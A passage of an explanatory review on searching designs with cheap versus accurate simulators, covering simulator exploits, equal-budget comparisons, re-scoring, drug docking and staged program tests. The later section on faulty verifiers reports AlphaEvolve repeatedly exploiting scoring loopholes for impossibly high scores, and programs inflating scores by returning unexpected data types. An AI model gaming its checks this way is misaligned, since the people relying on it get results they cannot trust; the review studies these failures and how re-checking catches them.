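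In Sims's case, the valid designs came from new runs in a repaired simulator, so the exploits helped only because he noticed them and stopped to fix the cause. Once an exploit has revealed a bug, the engineer learns nothing more if the search keeps breeding from it for another million evaluations. A fast simulator is good for finding such bugs early, in short trial runs, but many of them will be specific to that simulator. Fixing them doesn't add the friction or turbulence that the model left out.

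Someone also has to notice the exploit. Peter Krcah scored simulated creatures on how high they lifted the block that had started closest to the ground, and some results improved nearly tenfold. He learned only by watching these creatures that they were tall poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping. Lehman and colleagues recommend looking at simulated solutions regularly for this reason.

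The repairs take people's time, and they may not end. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which their energy model did not rule out. They patched the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### What the stories leave out

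None of these stories clearly combines a crude simulator, a long search and a result that passed a hardware test. The dead-motor arm took a long search but had no reported hardware test. Bentley's table passed its test in somebody's home, but the account doesn't give the number of evaluations. Thompson's tone circuit needed a long search and worked in reality, but the search didn't use a simulator.

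The missing combination may well exist, since Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being striking, not to compare simulators. Their collection also can't show how many surprises people missed. If a team switches to an accurate simulator and tries a tenth as many candidates, it can't report a gait it might have found in a broader search. This gap in the evidence makes premise 4 look weaker than it may be. Choosing the most memorable cases has the opposite effect, because it leaves out long searches that produced only what the experimenters expected.

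Exploits are probably under-reported too. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. They suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, although it would still rely on self-reports.

Repeated runs give firmer evidence than single stories, but few of the stories include a figure for how often the result appeared. In one exception, Richard Lenski and his colleagues evolved self-copying computer programs and found that a complex logical function appeared in about half of the populations, with a different solution each time.

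A quality-diversity search could supply much of the missing evidence with little extra work. The program would only have to record the evaluation at which it first filled each cell of the archive. Researchers would then know which behaviours appeared only in the last nine-tenths of the search, and could test a random sample of them on a robot.

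## Cheap and accurate simulators compared at equal cost

Experiments that give two searches the same budget but different simulators seem rare. Those below come from robot navigation, genetic circuits, program search and the testing of self-driving software, and their results don't all agree.

### Navigation without physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to navigate unfamiliar buildings. Each robot has a depth camera, an estimate of its own movement and the position of its goal relative to the starting point, but no map. Once a second, a neural network called the policy chooses the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

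The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a single policy through trial and error. The budget therefore sets the number of practice steps rather than the number of candidates, and each step is one second of robot movement.

The comparison used a kinematic simulation and a dynamic one. The kinematic simulation has no physics. It computes where the chosen speeds would take the robot in one second and moves it straight there, or leaves it in place if it would hit something. In the dynamic simulation, a walking controller turns the chosen speeds into torques at the leg joints, and a physics engine computes the forces and contacts 240 times per second.

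Kinematic training for a small robot called the A1 covered about 500 million steps in three days, while dynamic training covered about 50 million in seven, a difference of roughly 23 times per day. Truong and colleagues then tested both policies in the dynamic simulation. The kinematic policy succeeded 12 percentage points more often, even though it had never controlled simulated legs before.

They also compared policies trained for equal computing time, three days on eight graphics processors, using three robots and two simulation packages, Habitat and iGibson. For all three robots, kinematic training did better than training with full physics, even when the tests used full physics. For example, the A1 policies trained in iGibson had success rates of 62.1% with kinematic training and 24.2% with full-physics training.

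These tests used a better walking controller that was too slow to use in dynamic training. Switching controllers might have disadvantaged the dynamic policies, but the kinematically trained policies also outperformed them with the original controller, with one exception.

The physical tests used Spot, a larger robot made by Boston Dynamics, in the furnished lobby of an office building. Each row of the table covers 15 attempts, in which three policies each tried the same five routes. A close approach means coming within 20 cm of an obstacle.

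| Training | Success in simulated lobby | Success in real lobby | Commands per attempt | Close approaches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93.3% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60.0% | 40.0% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 20.0% | 67.7% | 76.8 | 12.9 |

(The paper gives 67.7%, although ten successes out of 15 would be 66.7%.) The policies trained with physics tended to move slowly and get stuck near obstacles. The detailed simulation also predicted their performance poorly, greatly underestimating the iGibson policies and overestimating the Habitat ones.

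### More practice or less false physics

Truong and colleagues give two explanations: the kinematic policies had far more practice, and the dynamic policies had adapted to details of the simulated physics that were wrong for the real robot. The difference matters for premise 5 because a faster physics engine would remove the kinematic advantage if it came from practice, but would only let the dynamic policies learn the wrong details more thoroughly if the inaccurate physics was the reason.

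One could separate these explanations by comparing policies after the same number of steps, so that only the physics differed. Their evidence is less direct. They describe the A1 policies as trained to convergence, meaning that further training no longer helped much. If that is true of the dynamic policy after 50 million steps, lack of training can't be the full explanation.

The evidence for false physics comes from moving policies between the two packages. The A1 policy trained with physics in Habitat succeeded 49.8% of the time there but only 22.3% with physics in iGibson, although both packages use the same physics engine. The difference grew during training, from 7.8 points after 12 million steps to 27.2 after 50 million. The trend was weaker for the other two robots, and Spot's difference fell from 21.6 to 15.6 points in the second half of training. Some of this growth is to be expected,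 because a policy that rarely succeeds in one package can't do much worse in the other.

The results on the real Spot hint that the amount of practice wasn't the only thing that mattered. iGibson is much slower than Habitat, so its dynamic policies had presumably practised less, yet they succeeded in ten of 15 attempts, compared with six for Habitat's. A difference that small could easily be chance.

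It is also doubtful whether the dynamic simulation was the more accurate one for this task. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's walking controller, so Truong and colleagues had to simulate a different one. The kinematic simulation only assumes that Spot goes where the policy sends it, which is nearly true. When the team sent the real robot random commands of up to 50 cm per second, its speed typically differed from the commanded speed by 5 to 7 cm per second.

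They then added random errors of this size, based on 6,000 measurements, to the kinematic simulation. The policies still succeeded every time, and their path efficiency (the length of the shortest route as a share of the distance walked) rose from about 83% to 89%. The change made the simulation more accurate with almost no extra computing, because it only required drawing a few random numbers per step. Like Jakobi's minimal simulations, the simulation modelled only what the task needed.

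The method needs a good walking controller that already works on the robot, and it suits only tasks that a policy can carry out through high-level commands, such as navigation or moving objects around a room. Truong and colleagues exclude dexterous manipulation and learning to walk, for which they consider high-fidelity simulators essential. A kinematic simulation couldn't have produced any of the gaits in the earlier sections, because the simulated robot's legs don't push on the floor.

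### Fidelity regret

A genetic circuit is a piece of DNA that makes a living cell behave like a logic circuit, for example by producing a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Biologists build these circuits from libraries of gates that they have measured individually. Many choices of gates give the same logic in theory but work very differently in a cell, so a designer needs a simulator to rank them.

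In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) compared five levels of simulation for circuits of three or four gates. The times in the table are for one evaluation during a search, except response time, which Flynn measured separately.

| Level | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Whether the logic gives the right outputs | 0.4 ms |
| Average response | Gap between the weakest "on" output and the strongest "off" output, using each gate's average behaviour | 0.9 ms |
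| Single-cell | Gap between the average "on" and "off" outputs, minus their spread across individual cells | 63 ms |
| Growth burden | How fast the cell grows while carrying the circuit, for the worst combination of inputs | 2.1 ms |
| Response time | How quickly the output switches on | 475 ms |

The wiring level gives every valid choice of gates the same score, so it can't rank them. Flynn therefore mostly used average response as the fast simulator and one of the slower levels as the reference.

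Fidelity regret is the quality lost by trusting the cheap simulator's favourite. If *s*<sub>ref</sub>(*d*) is the reference score of a design *d*, and *d*<sub>cheap</sub> is the design that the cheap simulator ranks highest, then

regret = max<sub>*d*</sub> *s*<sub>ref</sub>(*d*) − *s*<sub>ref</sub>(*d*<sub>cheap</sub>).

Suppose the reference gives the best design a score of 0.9, the worst 0.1, and the design the cheap simulator ranks highest 0.6. The regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the full range of 0.8 gives a normalized regret of 0.375, on a scale where 0 is the best design and 1 is the worst.

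This measure doesn't depend on an optimizer, because Flynn scored all 21,362 combinations of gates from five libraries covering three organisms. We therefore know exactly which combination the cheap simulator scores highest. The regret is what an engineer would still lose after trying every combination in the cheap simulator.

Over 72 comparisons, the mean normalized regret was 0.369. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only six. In a yeast library, it averaged 0.113 against the single-cell score but 0.801 against growth burden. Over all libraries, the median top-ranked design beat about 93% of designs on the single-cell score. On growth burden it beat about 55%, barely better than a random pick.

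Individual values are less reliable than the overall pattern because Flynn evaluated each combination with its gates in only one order. In eight checks that covered every order, regret stayed positive, but one value fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

### Two seconds of computing

Flynn then gave real optimizers 2.0 seconds, enough for about 2,130 evaluations of average response, 970 of growth burden or 32 of the single-cell score. Evaluating growth burden takes 2.2 times as long as evaluating average response, and evaluating the single-cell score takes 67.4 times as long. Each result below is an average over 40 runs, half with an evolutionary optimizer and half with a reinforcement-learning one.

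The figures are shares of the achievable gain. A search scores 0 if it ends with the cheap simulator's top-ranked design, 1 if it finds the best design under the reference, and below 0 if it ends with something worse than that top-ranked design.

| Library | Reference | Cost ratio | Cheap-only search | Accurate-only search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Growth burden | 2.2 | 0.007 | 0.944 |
| *E. coli* | Growth burden | 2.2 | −0.724 | 0.555 |
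| Yeast | Single-cell | 67.4 | −0.720 | −2.168 |
| *E. coli* | Single-cell | 67.4 | 0.155 | 0.433 |

Accurate-only search won three of the four comparisons. With growth burden, it gave up only about half its evaluations in exchange for a score that measured the right quantity. In the yeast library with the single-cell score, 32 evaluations weren't enough for either optimizer to move away from its starting point, so premises 2 and 3 described the outcome well. But 32 evaluations were enough to win in the *E. coli* library, so the cost ratio alone doesn't determine which search wins.

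The loss in yeast may be smaller than it appears from the figure of −2.168. In the yeast circuits that Flynn scored exhaustively, the design that the cheap simulator ranked highest was below the best design by at most 13% of the range. When the achievable gain is that small, even a moderately bad design produces a large negative share of it.

The score-plus-error model gives a similar result. With these numbers of evaluations, the cheap score must have a correlation above about 0.60 with the single-cell score, but above about 0.94 with growth burden. Flynn's rank correlations for individual gates ranged from 0.50 to 0.89 for single-cell measurements and from −0.26 to 0.26 for growth burden.

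Flynn also divided the two seconds between simulators, in the yeast library only. Against growth burden, a search that switched from the cheap simulator to the accurate one halfway through recovered 0.783 of the gain, and one that switched after a quarter of the budget recovered 0.890. A search that started with the accurate simulator and finished with the cheap one recovered only 0.169, so the second half undid most of what the first could have achieved. None of these schedules matched the 0.944 of accurate-only search. Against the single-cell score, no mixed schedule was reliably better than cheap-only search. (Re-scoring the cheap simulator's favourites worked better over a wider range of cases, and the next section covers it.)

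Making the cheap simulator's score more cautious didn't help much. Flynn ran several copies of the simulator with slightly different parameters and either penalized designs whose scores varied between copies or judged each design by its worst results. These methods did worse than the simulator's plain score in three of the four cases. All the copies had the same omissions, so their scores could match and still be wrong.

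The two-second limit is artificial. Flynn's study scored every combination of gates, and a designer could do the same in an afternoon. The limit represents problems where one accurate evaluation takes hours, and Flynn warns that the size of the losses is specific to this limit.

### One set of designs, two references

In another experiment, Flynn tested whether searching harder is harmful in itself. Language models proposed circuits for the yeast library, and the cheap simulator chose among them. Flynn then scored the same designs against two references, growth burden and a second single-cell measure of how clearly the "on" and "off" cells separate.

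As the search got longer, normalized regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 against growth burden but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 against the separation measure. The proposals and choices were identical, so the opposite trends must come from the references.

The reason is in the exhaustive scores, where the cheap simulator's top-ranked design has a regret of 0.771 against growth burden and exactly zero against separation. A longer search gets closer to that design, so its regret moves towards 0.771 for growth burden and towards zero for separation. Premise 7 therefore needs a condition, because trying more candidates does harm only when the cheap simulator's top-ranked designs are bad by the standard that matters.

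In the wider set of language-model runs, regret rose with effort when the model was given the cheap simulator's scores for its earlier designs and could build on them, but not when it produced more independent proposals. Over five rounds of refinement, regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742. This is the same difference as between breeding from exploits and drawing candidates independently. Regret was also slightly higher with a more capable model, by an average of 0.053 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 over the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 reached the exact design that the cheap simulator scored highest in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for Haiku 4.5.

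Flynn's results are weaker evidence about accuracy than they look, because the levels measure partly different things, and growth burden isn't just a more accurate measure of signal strength. Even with perfect simulation, a search for strong signals would miss the circuits that burden the cell least, so the contrast between 0.007 and 0.944 mostly shows the effect of optimizing the wrong quantity. Flynn acknowledges that the levels mix differences in accuracy with differences in what is measured. It presents the experiment with two references as a way to separate them, but the separation is incomplete because one of the references is growth burden. The comparison between average response and the single-cell score is closer to a test of fidelity, and its results were opposite in the two libraries.

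Nobody tested a whole circuit in the laboratory for this study. The reference scores combine laboratory measurements of single gates, and the error from combining them is unknown. The published single-cell table for the *E. coli* library also has a misplaced decimal point, and correcting it lowered one absolute regret from 1.176 to 0.879. Flynn hasn't released the code or the derived data, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

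### Short and long training runs

A program search can save computation by running shorter evaluations in the same simulator. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms. They scored each rewritten algorithm by training controllers with it, usually in a simulated robot or driving task. A short evaluation trained one controller for 50,000 steps and took about nine minutes. A medium one trained two controllers for 200,000 steps each, and a full one usually trained three for a million steps each, which took about five hours.

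They compared searches that used only one of these lengths. A search could test 240 candidates with short evaluations, about 50 with medium ones or, depending on the algorithm, 13 to 43 with full ones. Each search's winner then got a full evaluation. Over eight combinations of task and algorithm, the average scores were 0.687 for the short searches, 0.694 for the medium and 0.700 for the full. These differences are far smaller than the variation between tasks, which suggests that 240 rough scores were about as useful as a few dozen good ones.

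The results behind these averages differ by algorithm. On the four tasks that used the SAC algorithm, short evaluations scored 0.728 and full ones 0.700. On both tasks that used PPO, full evaluations did best. Short evaluations are known to favour algorithms that learn quickly at first and to reject slow starters that would have done better in the end.

The computing budgets were only roughly equal. By the average timings for SAC, 240 short evaluations take about 37 hours and 13 full ones about 65, so the short search may have done as well with little more than half the computing. Those timings exclude the language model, which had to write 18 times as many programs for the short search. Li and colleagues didn't count how many different kinds of algorithm each search found.

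### Counting kinds of failure

Success rates and regret describe how good the winner is, but premises 3 and 4 are about variety. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured variety by counting the kinds of valid result in searches for traffic situations that make self-driving software fail. A candidate is a situation described by a few numbers, such as the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. A failure is a collision, a dangerously close approach or a similar violation.

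The cheap simulators gave the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and moved the cars by simple geometry. The accurate ones used detailed vehicle physics, and in two of the three scenarios they also produced laser-scanner readings that the software had to interpret. A test in an accurate simulator took 1.8 to 4 times as long as one in a cheap simulator.

Within each scenario, every search ran for the same length of time, between 2.5 and 6 hours, and Sorokin and colleagues repeated each one six times. They re-ran every reported failure in the accurate simulator and discarded those that didn't recur. They then described the confirmed failures by features such as smallest distance and speed, and used a clustering program to sort them into types. Coverage is the share of these types that a method found. The rows marked "both" are for their own method, which uses a trained classifier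 to choose a simulator for each test.

| Scenario | Simulator | Tests per run | Confirmed failures per run | Coverage of failure types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Cheap | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| | Accurate | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| | Both | 410 | 247 | 94% |
| Car cutting in | Cheap | 613 | 0 | 0% |
| | Accurate | 320 | 129 | 83% |
| | Both | 305 | 177 | 100% |
| Lane change on a highway | Cheap | 273 | 6 | 22% |
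| | Accurate | 70 | 16 | 77% |
| | Both | 118 | 44 | 88% |

The cheap simulator allowed up to four times as many tests but found fewer kinds of valid failure in every scenario. In the cutting-in scenario, six runs using only the cheap simulator made nearly 3,700 tests without a confirmed failure. More tests would probably not have helped, because the score guiding the search led it to the wrong situations. When Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of situations in both simulators, the results matched for most of them, but nearly all the matches were safe situations. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of cases.

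This is the most direct evidence here against the case for breadth, but the accurate simulators took only two to four times as long to run. Premise 2 gives breadth little support at that ratio, and a less accurate simulator that was 1,000 times faster might have done better. Coverage also depends on the number of confirmed failures, since a method that finds only six can't cover many types.

But a search can find many failures and still cover few types. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a search in which a surrogate model replaced the accurate simulator whenever the model's prediction seemed reliable. In the pedestrian scenario, this search found 164 confirmed failures per run, more than twice as many as accurate-only search, but it kept finding the same few kinds and covered only 11% of the types.

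The faster simulator did worse even though its time budget excluded the confirmation runs. The method that used both simulators also had an advantage, because its budget excluded the 7.4 hours of paired runs needed to train the classifier for the first two scenarios. When Sorokin and colleagues included this training time, spread over six searches, the method's average time per confirmed failure rose from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate's 99. None of the tests used a real car, so the failures are valid only by the standard of the accurate simulator.

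The method that used both simulators had the highest coverage in every scenario. In the cutting-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests than accurate-only search, so speed can't explain its higher coverage there. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator creates a different search landscape, so switching between them finds failures that using either alone would miss.

Other equal-cost comparisons also favour mixing levels of accuracy. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) trained a simulated running robot with gravity at 1, 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times the correct strength. At equal cost, moving between these levels did clearly better than training only at the least accurate level or only at the most accurate one. Wrong gravity doesn't make a simulator faster, so the difference in cost was presumably notional. In chemical process design,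 a more practical setting, *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) reports that a mixed search matched or beat accurate-only search at the same total cost, with about 65–80% fewer accurate evaluations.

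## Searching cheaply and re-checking accurately

Engineers usually combine two simulators. They search widely with one that takes little compute, then run the accurate one on the highest-scoring candidates, which is called re-scoring. They build whichever candidate does best in the accurate simulator. A candidate that exploits a flaw in the first simulator can still waste a run of the accurate one, but it can't do best there unless the accurate simulator has the same flaw.

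### Two simulators on one budget

In the earlier bell-curve example, the engineer had a budget of 100,000 units, and each evaluation took 1 unit in the cheap simulator or 100 in the accurate one. When the correlation *r* between cheap score and true value was 0.74, picking the top scorer from 1,000 accurate evaluations or from 100,000 cheap ones gave equally good designs, about 3.24 standard deviations above the average.

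Suppose the engineer instead spends half the budget on 50,000 cheap evaluations and the other half on accurate evaluations of the top 500, or 1%. The cheap scores of these 500 average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their true values average 0.74 × 2.67, or about 1.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The best of 500 draws from a bell curve is about three standard deviations above the average, or about 4.1 here. An exact calculation gives 4.21, because the true values of the 500 don't quite follow a bell curve. Evaluating all 50,000 designs accurately would raise this only to 4.23 and take 5 million units.

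The table shows other ways to divide the same budget, for this cheap simulator and for a worse one.

| Cheap evaluations | Accurate evaluations | Winner's value, *r* = 0.74 | Winner's value, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 3.25 | 2.20 |
| 99,000 | 10 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| 90,000 | 100 | 4.25 | 3.88 |
| 66,000 | 340 | 4.25 | 4.01 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 4.21 | 4.02 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 3.85 | 3.77 |
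| 0 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Ten accurate evaluations, 1% of the budget, bring most of the improvement when *r* is 0.74. Re-scoring also makes the quality of the cheap simulator matter much less. Lowering *r* to 0.5 reduces the winner's value by a third in a cheap-only search, but by only about 5% when the engineer re-scores 500 designs. Even when *r* is 0.25, the winner's value is about 3.6 with the even split. The cheap simulator only has to put some very good designs in its top 1%, rather than identify the best one.

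Rare exploits do little harm here. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, the 50,000 candidates evaluated in the less accurate simulator will include about five. These take five of the 500 places for re-checking, and the accurate simulator exposes them. At the same rate, a search of 100,000 candidates using only the less accurate simulator almost always ended with a worthless winner.

Common exploits, however, can crowd out legitimate designs. If one candidate in 100 is an exploit that outscores every legitimate design, the search will find about 500, enough to fill all the places. Passing on 1,000 candidates would leave room for 500 legitimate ones, but re-scoring them would take the whole budget. When exploits fill the places, nearly every candidate fails re-scoring, so the engineer at least learns that something is wrong and can repair the simulator used for the search.

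### How many candidates to pass on

In the 1990s, Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues developed a theory of this choice called ordinal optimization. They observed that determining which of two designs is better usually takes far less simulation than measuring how much better it is. For example, a simulator that overstates every robot's speed by 40% still ranks the robots correctly. They also proposed accepting any design that is good enough, such as one of the best 5%, because finding the very best takes far more computing.

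Even random selection does well when the goal is only to find one of many good designs. Suppose there are 1,000 designs and any of the best 50 will do. An engineer who picks 50 at random and evaluates them accurately has a 93% chance of including at least one of the best 50. A fast, approximate simulator that ranks designs better than chance can reach the same probability with fewer picks. The theory relates the number of picks needed to the size of the simulator's errors and the number of good designs the engineer wants among the picks.

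The example with 50,000 designs shows why the modest goal helps. If *r* drops from 0.74 to 0.5, the chance that the single best design is among the 500 the engineer re-scores falls from about 87% to about 40%. But the winner's average value falls only from 4.21 to 4.02, because the 500 still include other designs that are nearly as good. This reasoning assumes that the ranking is no worse than random, which may not hold if the simulator ranks exploits first.

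Successive halving spreads the selection over several stages. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar helped popularize it in 2016 as a way to choose settings for machine-learning programs.

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by their results and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

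With 64 candidates and a budget of 384 runs of a noisy simulator, there are six rounds of 64 runs each.

| Round | Candidates | Runs for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 |

By the end, each of the last two candidates has had 63 runs, and averaging those runs cuts the random error to about 13% of a single run's. Dividing the budget evenly would give every candidate six runs and cut the error only to 41%. Instead of adding runs, the engineer can use a finer grid or a longer simulation in each round.

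A good candidate is most likely to be wrongly rejected in the first round. If its true value is one standard deviation of the noise above the cut-off, it still has a 16% chance of scoring below the cut-off on a single run. Extra repetitions would not prevent the loss of candidates that improve slowly at first, which tend to be rejected when training runs are short.

### A fixed share for re-scoring

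Flynn tested a simple rule on the genetic circuits in 360 cases, each with its own combination of gate library, circuit, reference score and budget. The rule uses 34% of the budget to accurately evaluate the designs that the low-compute simulator ranks highest, then picks the best of them. Flynn measured excess regret, which is how much more quality a method loses than the best achievable result for that case, as a share of the full range.

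| Method | Mean excess regret |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Accurate simulator only | 0.034 |
| 34% of the budget for re-scoring | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat cheap-only selection in 330 of the 360 cases. Compared with accurate-only selection, it did better in 161 cases, equally well in 37 and worse in 162, so its lower average must come from avoiding large losses rather than from winning more often. It did worst on response time, with a mean excess regret of 0.038, compared with 0.004 or less on the two single-cell scores.

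Flynn chose 34% using the same 360 cases, so the results probably make the rule look somewhat better than it is. Nobody has tried it on a new library. The bell-curve table gives some independent support, since re-scoring 340 designs takes 34% of the budget and comes within 0.01 of the best result in both columns. In the same table, the exact share matters little when *r* is 0.74, since 10% does just as well.

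A more elaborate rule did no better. It used a sample run on both simulators to estimate how well their rankings agreed, then selected between re-scoring, using only the accurate simulator, and accepting the design ranked first by the less accurate one. Its mean excess regret was 0.017. In 63 cases it converged on the wrong option as the sample grew, because two simulators can rank designs similarly overall but still differ on which are best.

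Successive halving also did well in Flynn's tests. It was significantly better than cheap-only selection in 990 of 1,152 comparisons, or 86%.

### Drug docking

Chemists who search for drugs among billions of molecules use docking, a fast estimate of how well each molecule binds to a protein. Docking is crude, so they have to re-score the results with a more accurate method. *Virtual Screening in Search for a Chemical Probe for Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme 2* (2021) explains that screening a billion molecules on 500 to 1,000 processor cores is feasible only if each molecule takes little more than a second on one core. At one second each, 1,000 cores need about 12 days. To be that fast, docking has to leave out many of the interactions between the molecule and the protein.

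Re-scoring matters more as libraries grow, because artifacts then take up more of the top ranks. According to the review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, docking scores improve with the logarithm of library size. If artifacts occur at a constant rate, a library ten times larger contains ten times as many artifacts, while the best scores not caused by artifacts improve only by a fixed amount.

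*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* tested re-scoring on past results for nine proteins. The new scores lowered the rank of molecules that had ranked highly but don't bind, and left the true binders mostly unaffected. The re-scoring methods use different approximations from docking, so they tend to make different errors.

The blog Practical Fragments (2024) compares three of these methods. Two of them, FACTS and GBMV, approximate the effect of the surrounding water. GBMV takes more computing than FACTS but did worse, catching at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagging nine true binders. The third, AB-FEP, estimates how strongly a molecule binds by gradually switching off its interactions with the protein. It also takes more computing than FACTS, and it caught 37 artifacts without flagging any of the molecules that had worked in the laboratory. Extra computing in the second stage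 therefore doesn't guarantee a better check. However, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) compared eight re-scoring methods on ten lists of molecules with laboratory results, and found that the best predictions usually came from the most sophisticated methods.

Some screens re-score molecules with a program closely related to the first. *A Pathway-Driven Computational Drug Discovery Framework Integrating Machine Learning and Virtual Screening* docked a library of natural products with Vina-GPU, passed the top 500 to AutoDock Vina, docked each three times and kept the 100 with the best average scores. The repeats reduce random error. But Vina-GPU is a faster version of AutoDock Vina, so a molecule that their shared scoring formula overrates will probably pass both stages.

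Chemists also put faster stages before docking. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes classifiers trained on one million docked molecules to predict which others are likely to score well. A statistical method lets the user control the error rate. *ChemSTEP* docks a representative sample, looks for molecules similar to the best ones, docks those and repeats. In tests on eight proteins, it found over 75% of the high-scoring molecules while docking less than 5% of the library. The high scorers it missed, up to a quarter, never reached docking or re-scoring.

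Before choosing molecules for the laboratory, chemists usually remove some near-duplicates. *Filtering and Hit Picking*, a guide to large docking campaigns, includes a novelty check and a step that groups similar molecules. Taking the best few from each group spreads the accurate evaluations over a wider range of designs than taking the overall top 500. It also helps when one family of artifacts fills the top of the ranking.

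### A second simulator for robots

Robotics teams often train a controller in one simulator and test it in another before they risk a real robot. For example, the 2024 software package Humanoid-Gym trains walking controllers in Isaac Gym and lets users check them in MuJoCo.

The second simulator doesn't have to be more accurate than the first, as long as its errors are different. Isaac Gym uses PhysX to calculate contacts, and MuJoCo uses another method. A controller that relies on the way PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart will probably fail in MuJoCo. But re-checking won't catch an error that both simulators share, such as modeling the feet as perfectly rigid.

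A training run usually produces only one controller, or a few saved versions, so these checks are more of a pass-or-fail test than a ranking. They also take little computing compared with training. But if the controller fails, the team doesn't immediately know which simulator is wrong. In Truong and colleagues' navigation experiments, the policies trained with full physics in iGibson did far better on the real robot than in the simulated lobby. A team that required 50% success in simulation would have rejected policies that worked reasonably well on the robot.

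### Staged tests in program search

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, can test programs in stages. The user supplies the scoring program and can include test cases of increasing difficulty (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A program moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones, and it must pass a small-scale trial before the main tests.

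AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluations because it needs relatively few candidates. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions of language-model samples, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate each one. A thousand evaluations of 100 hours take 100,000 compute-hours, while a million of 20 minutes take about 333,000. A better source of candidates can therefore make up for a narrower search, which is another exception to premise 3.

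Evaluation is still often the slowest part. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) calls it a frequent bottleneck in AlphaEvolve's design, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per program in one case. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), which evolves programs for optimization problems, saves time with a short first test. Each program gets 500 steps on small problems. If its average result is in the top 20% of all programs tested so far, it gets 1,000 steps on the full set.

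Some early tests carry no risk of rejecting a good program. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking a program's syntax and structure before running it, then checking that its output is correct, and only then measuring its performance. Rejecting a program that won't run loses nothing, except perhaps a parent for a working program. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026), Dubey, Rana and colleagues ran five such checks before using any GPU time. But a trial on small problems, like a crude simulator, can reject a program that would have been excellent on large ones.

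Dubey and colleagues also re-checked their best programs on different data. Their search used accuracy on one set of questions to choose parents, and accuracy on a separate set to choose the final program. A program that does well only on the first set is less likely to be chosen, much as a design that exploits one simulator is less likely to do well in another.

### Faulty verifiers in mathematics

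*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited loopholes in the verifiers, the programs that scored its answers. Often, a condition had to hold everywhere but the verifier tested it only at certain points. For example, if a function has to be positive between 0 and 1 and the verifier checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a function that dips below zero only near 0.15 will pass.

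Georgiev and colleagues' first problem concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The verifier estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions for which this estimate was badly wrong, and they received impossibly high scores. The researchers would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step widths, as they did successfully on similar problems. The overlap of such functions can be calculated exactly, so this removes the exploit without requiring a slower verifier.

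For other problems, AlphaEvolve searched with a quick score, and the result was confirmed in a different way. One problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping each other. AlphaEvolve searched in 11 dimensions for arrangements with almost no overlap, using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. A mathematical argument proved that if the total overlap was small enough, an arrangement with no overlap must exist nearby. This raised the largest number of spheres known to fit from 592 to 593. Another problem asks for the smallest area that a set of overlapping triangles can cover. The area was calculated with geometry software and then checked by sampling points.

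In mathematics, the second stage can be a proof, which leaves no error if it is correct. For one family of constructions, AlphaEvolve found the pattern, another AI system derived a formula and a proof, and a third translated the proof into a form a computer could check line by line. This worked only for the simpler cases. The four-dimensional version was too difficult for the automatic prover, so the mathematicians checked the proof themselves.

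No such proof exists for most engineering problems, so people have to look for exploits. AlphaEvolve users interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described programs that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the researchers recorded how often each program broke the required rule at each stage, along with its overall score. These records helped them notice when a perfect score came from a weak set of tests or a fault in the scoring.

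### Good designs that never get re-scored

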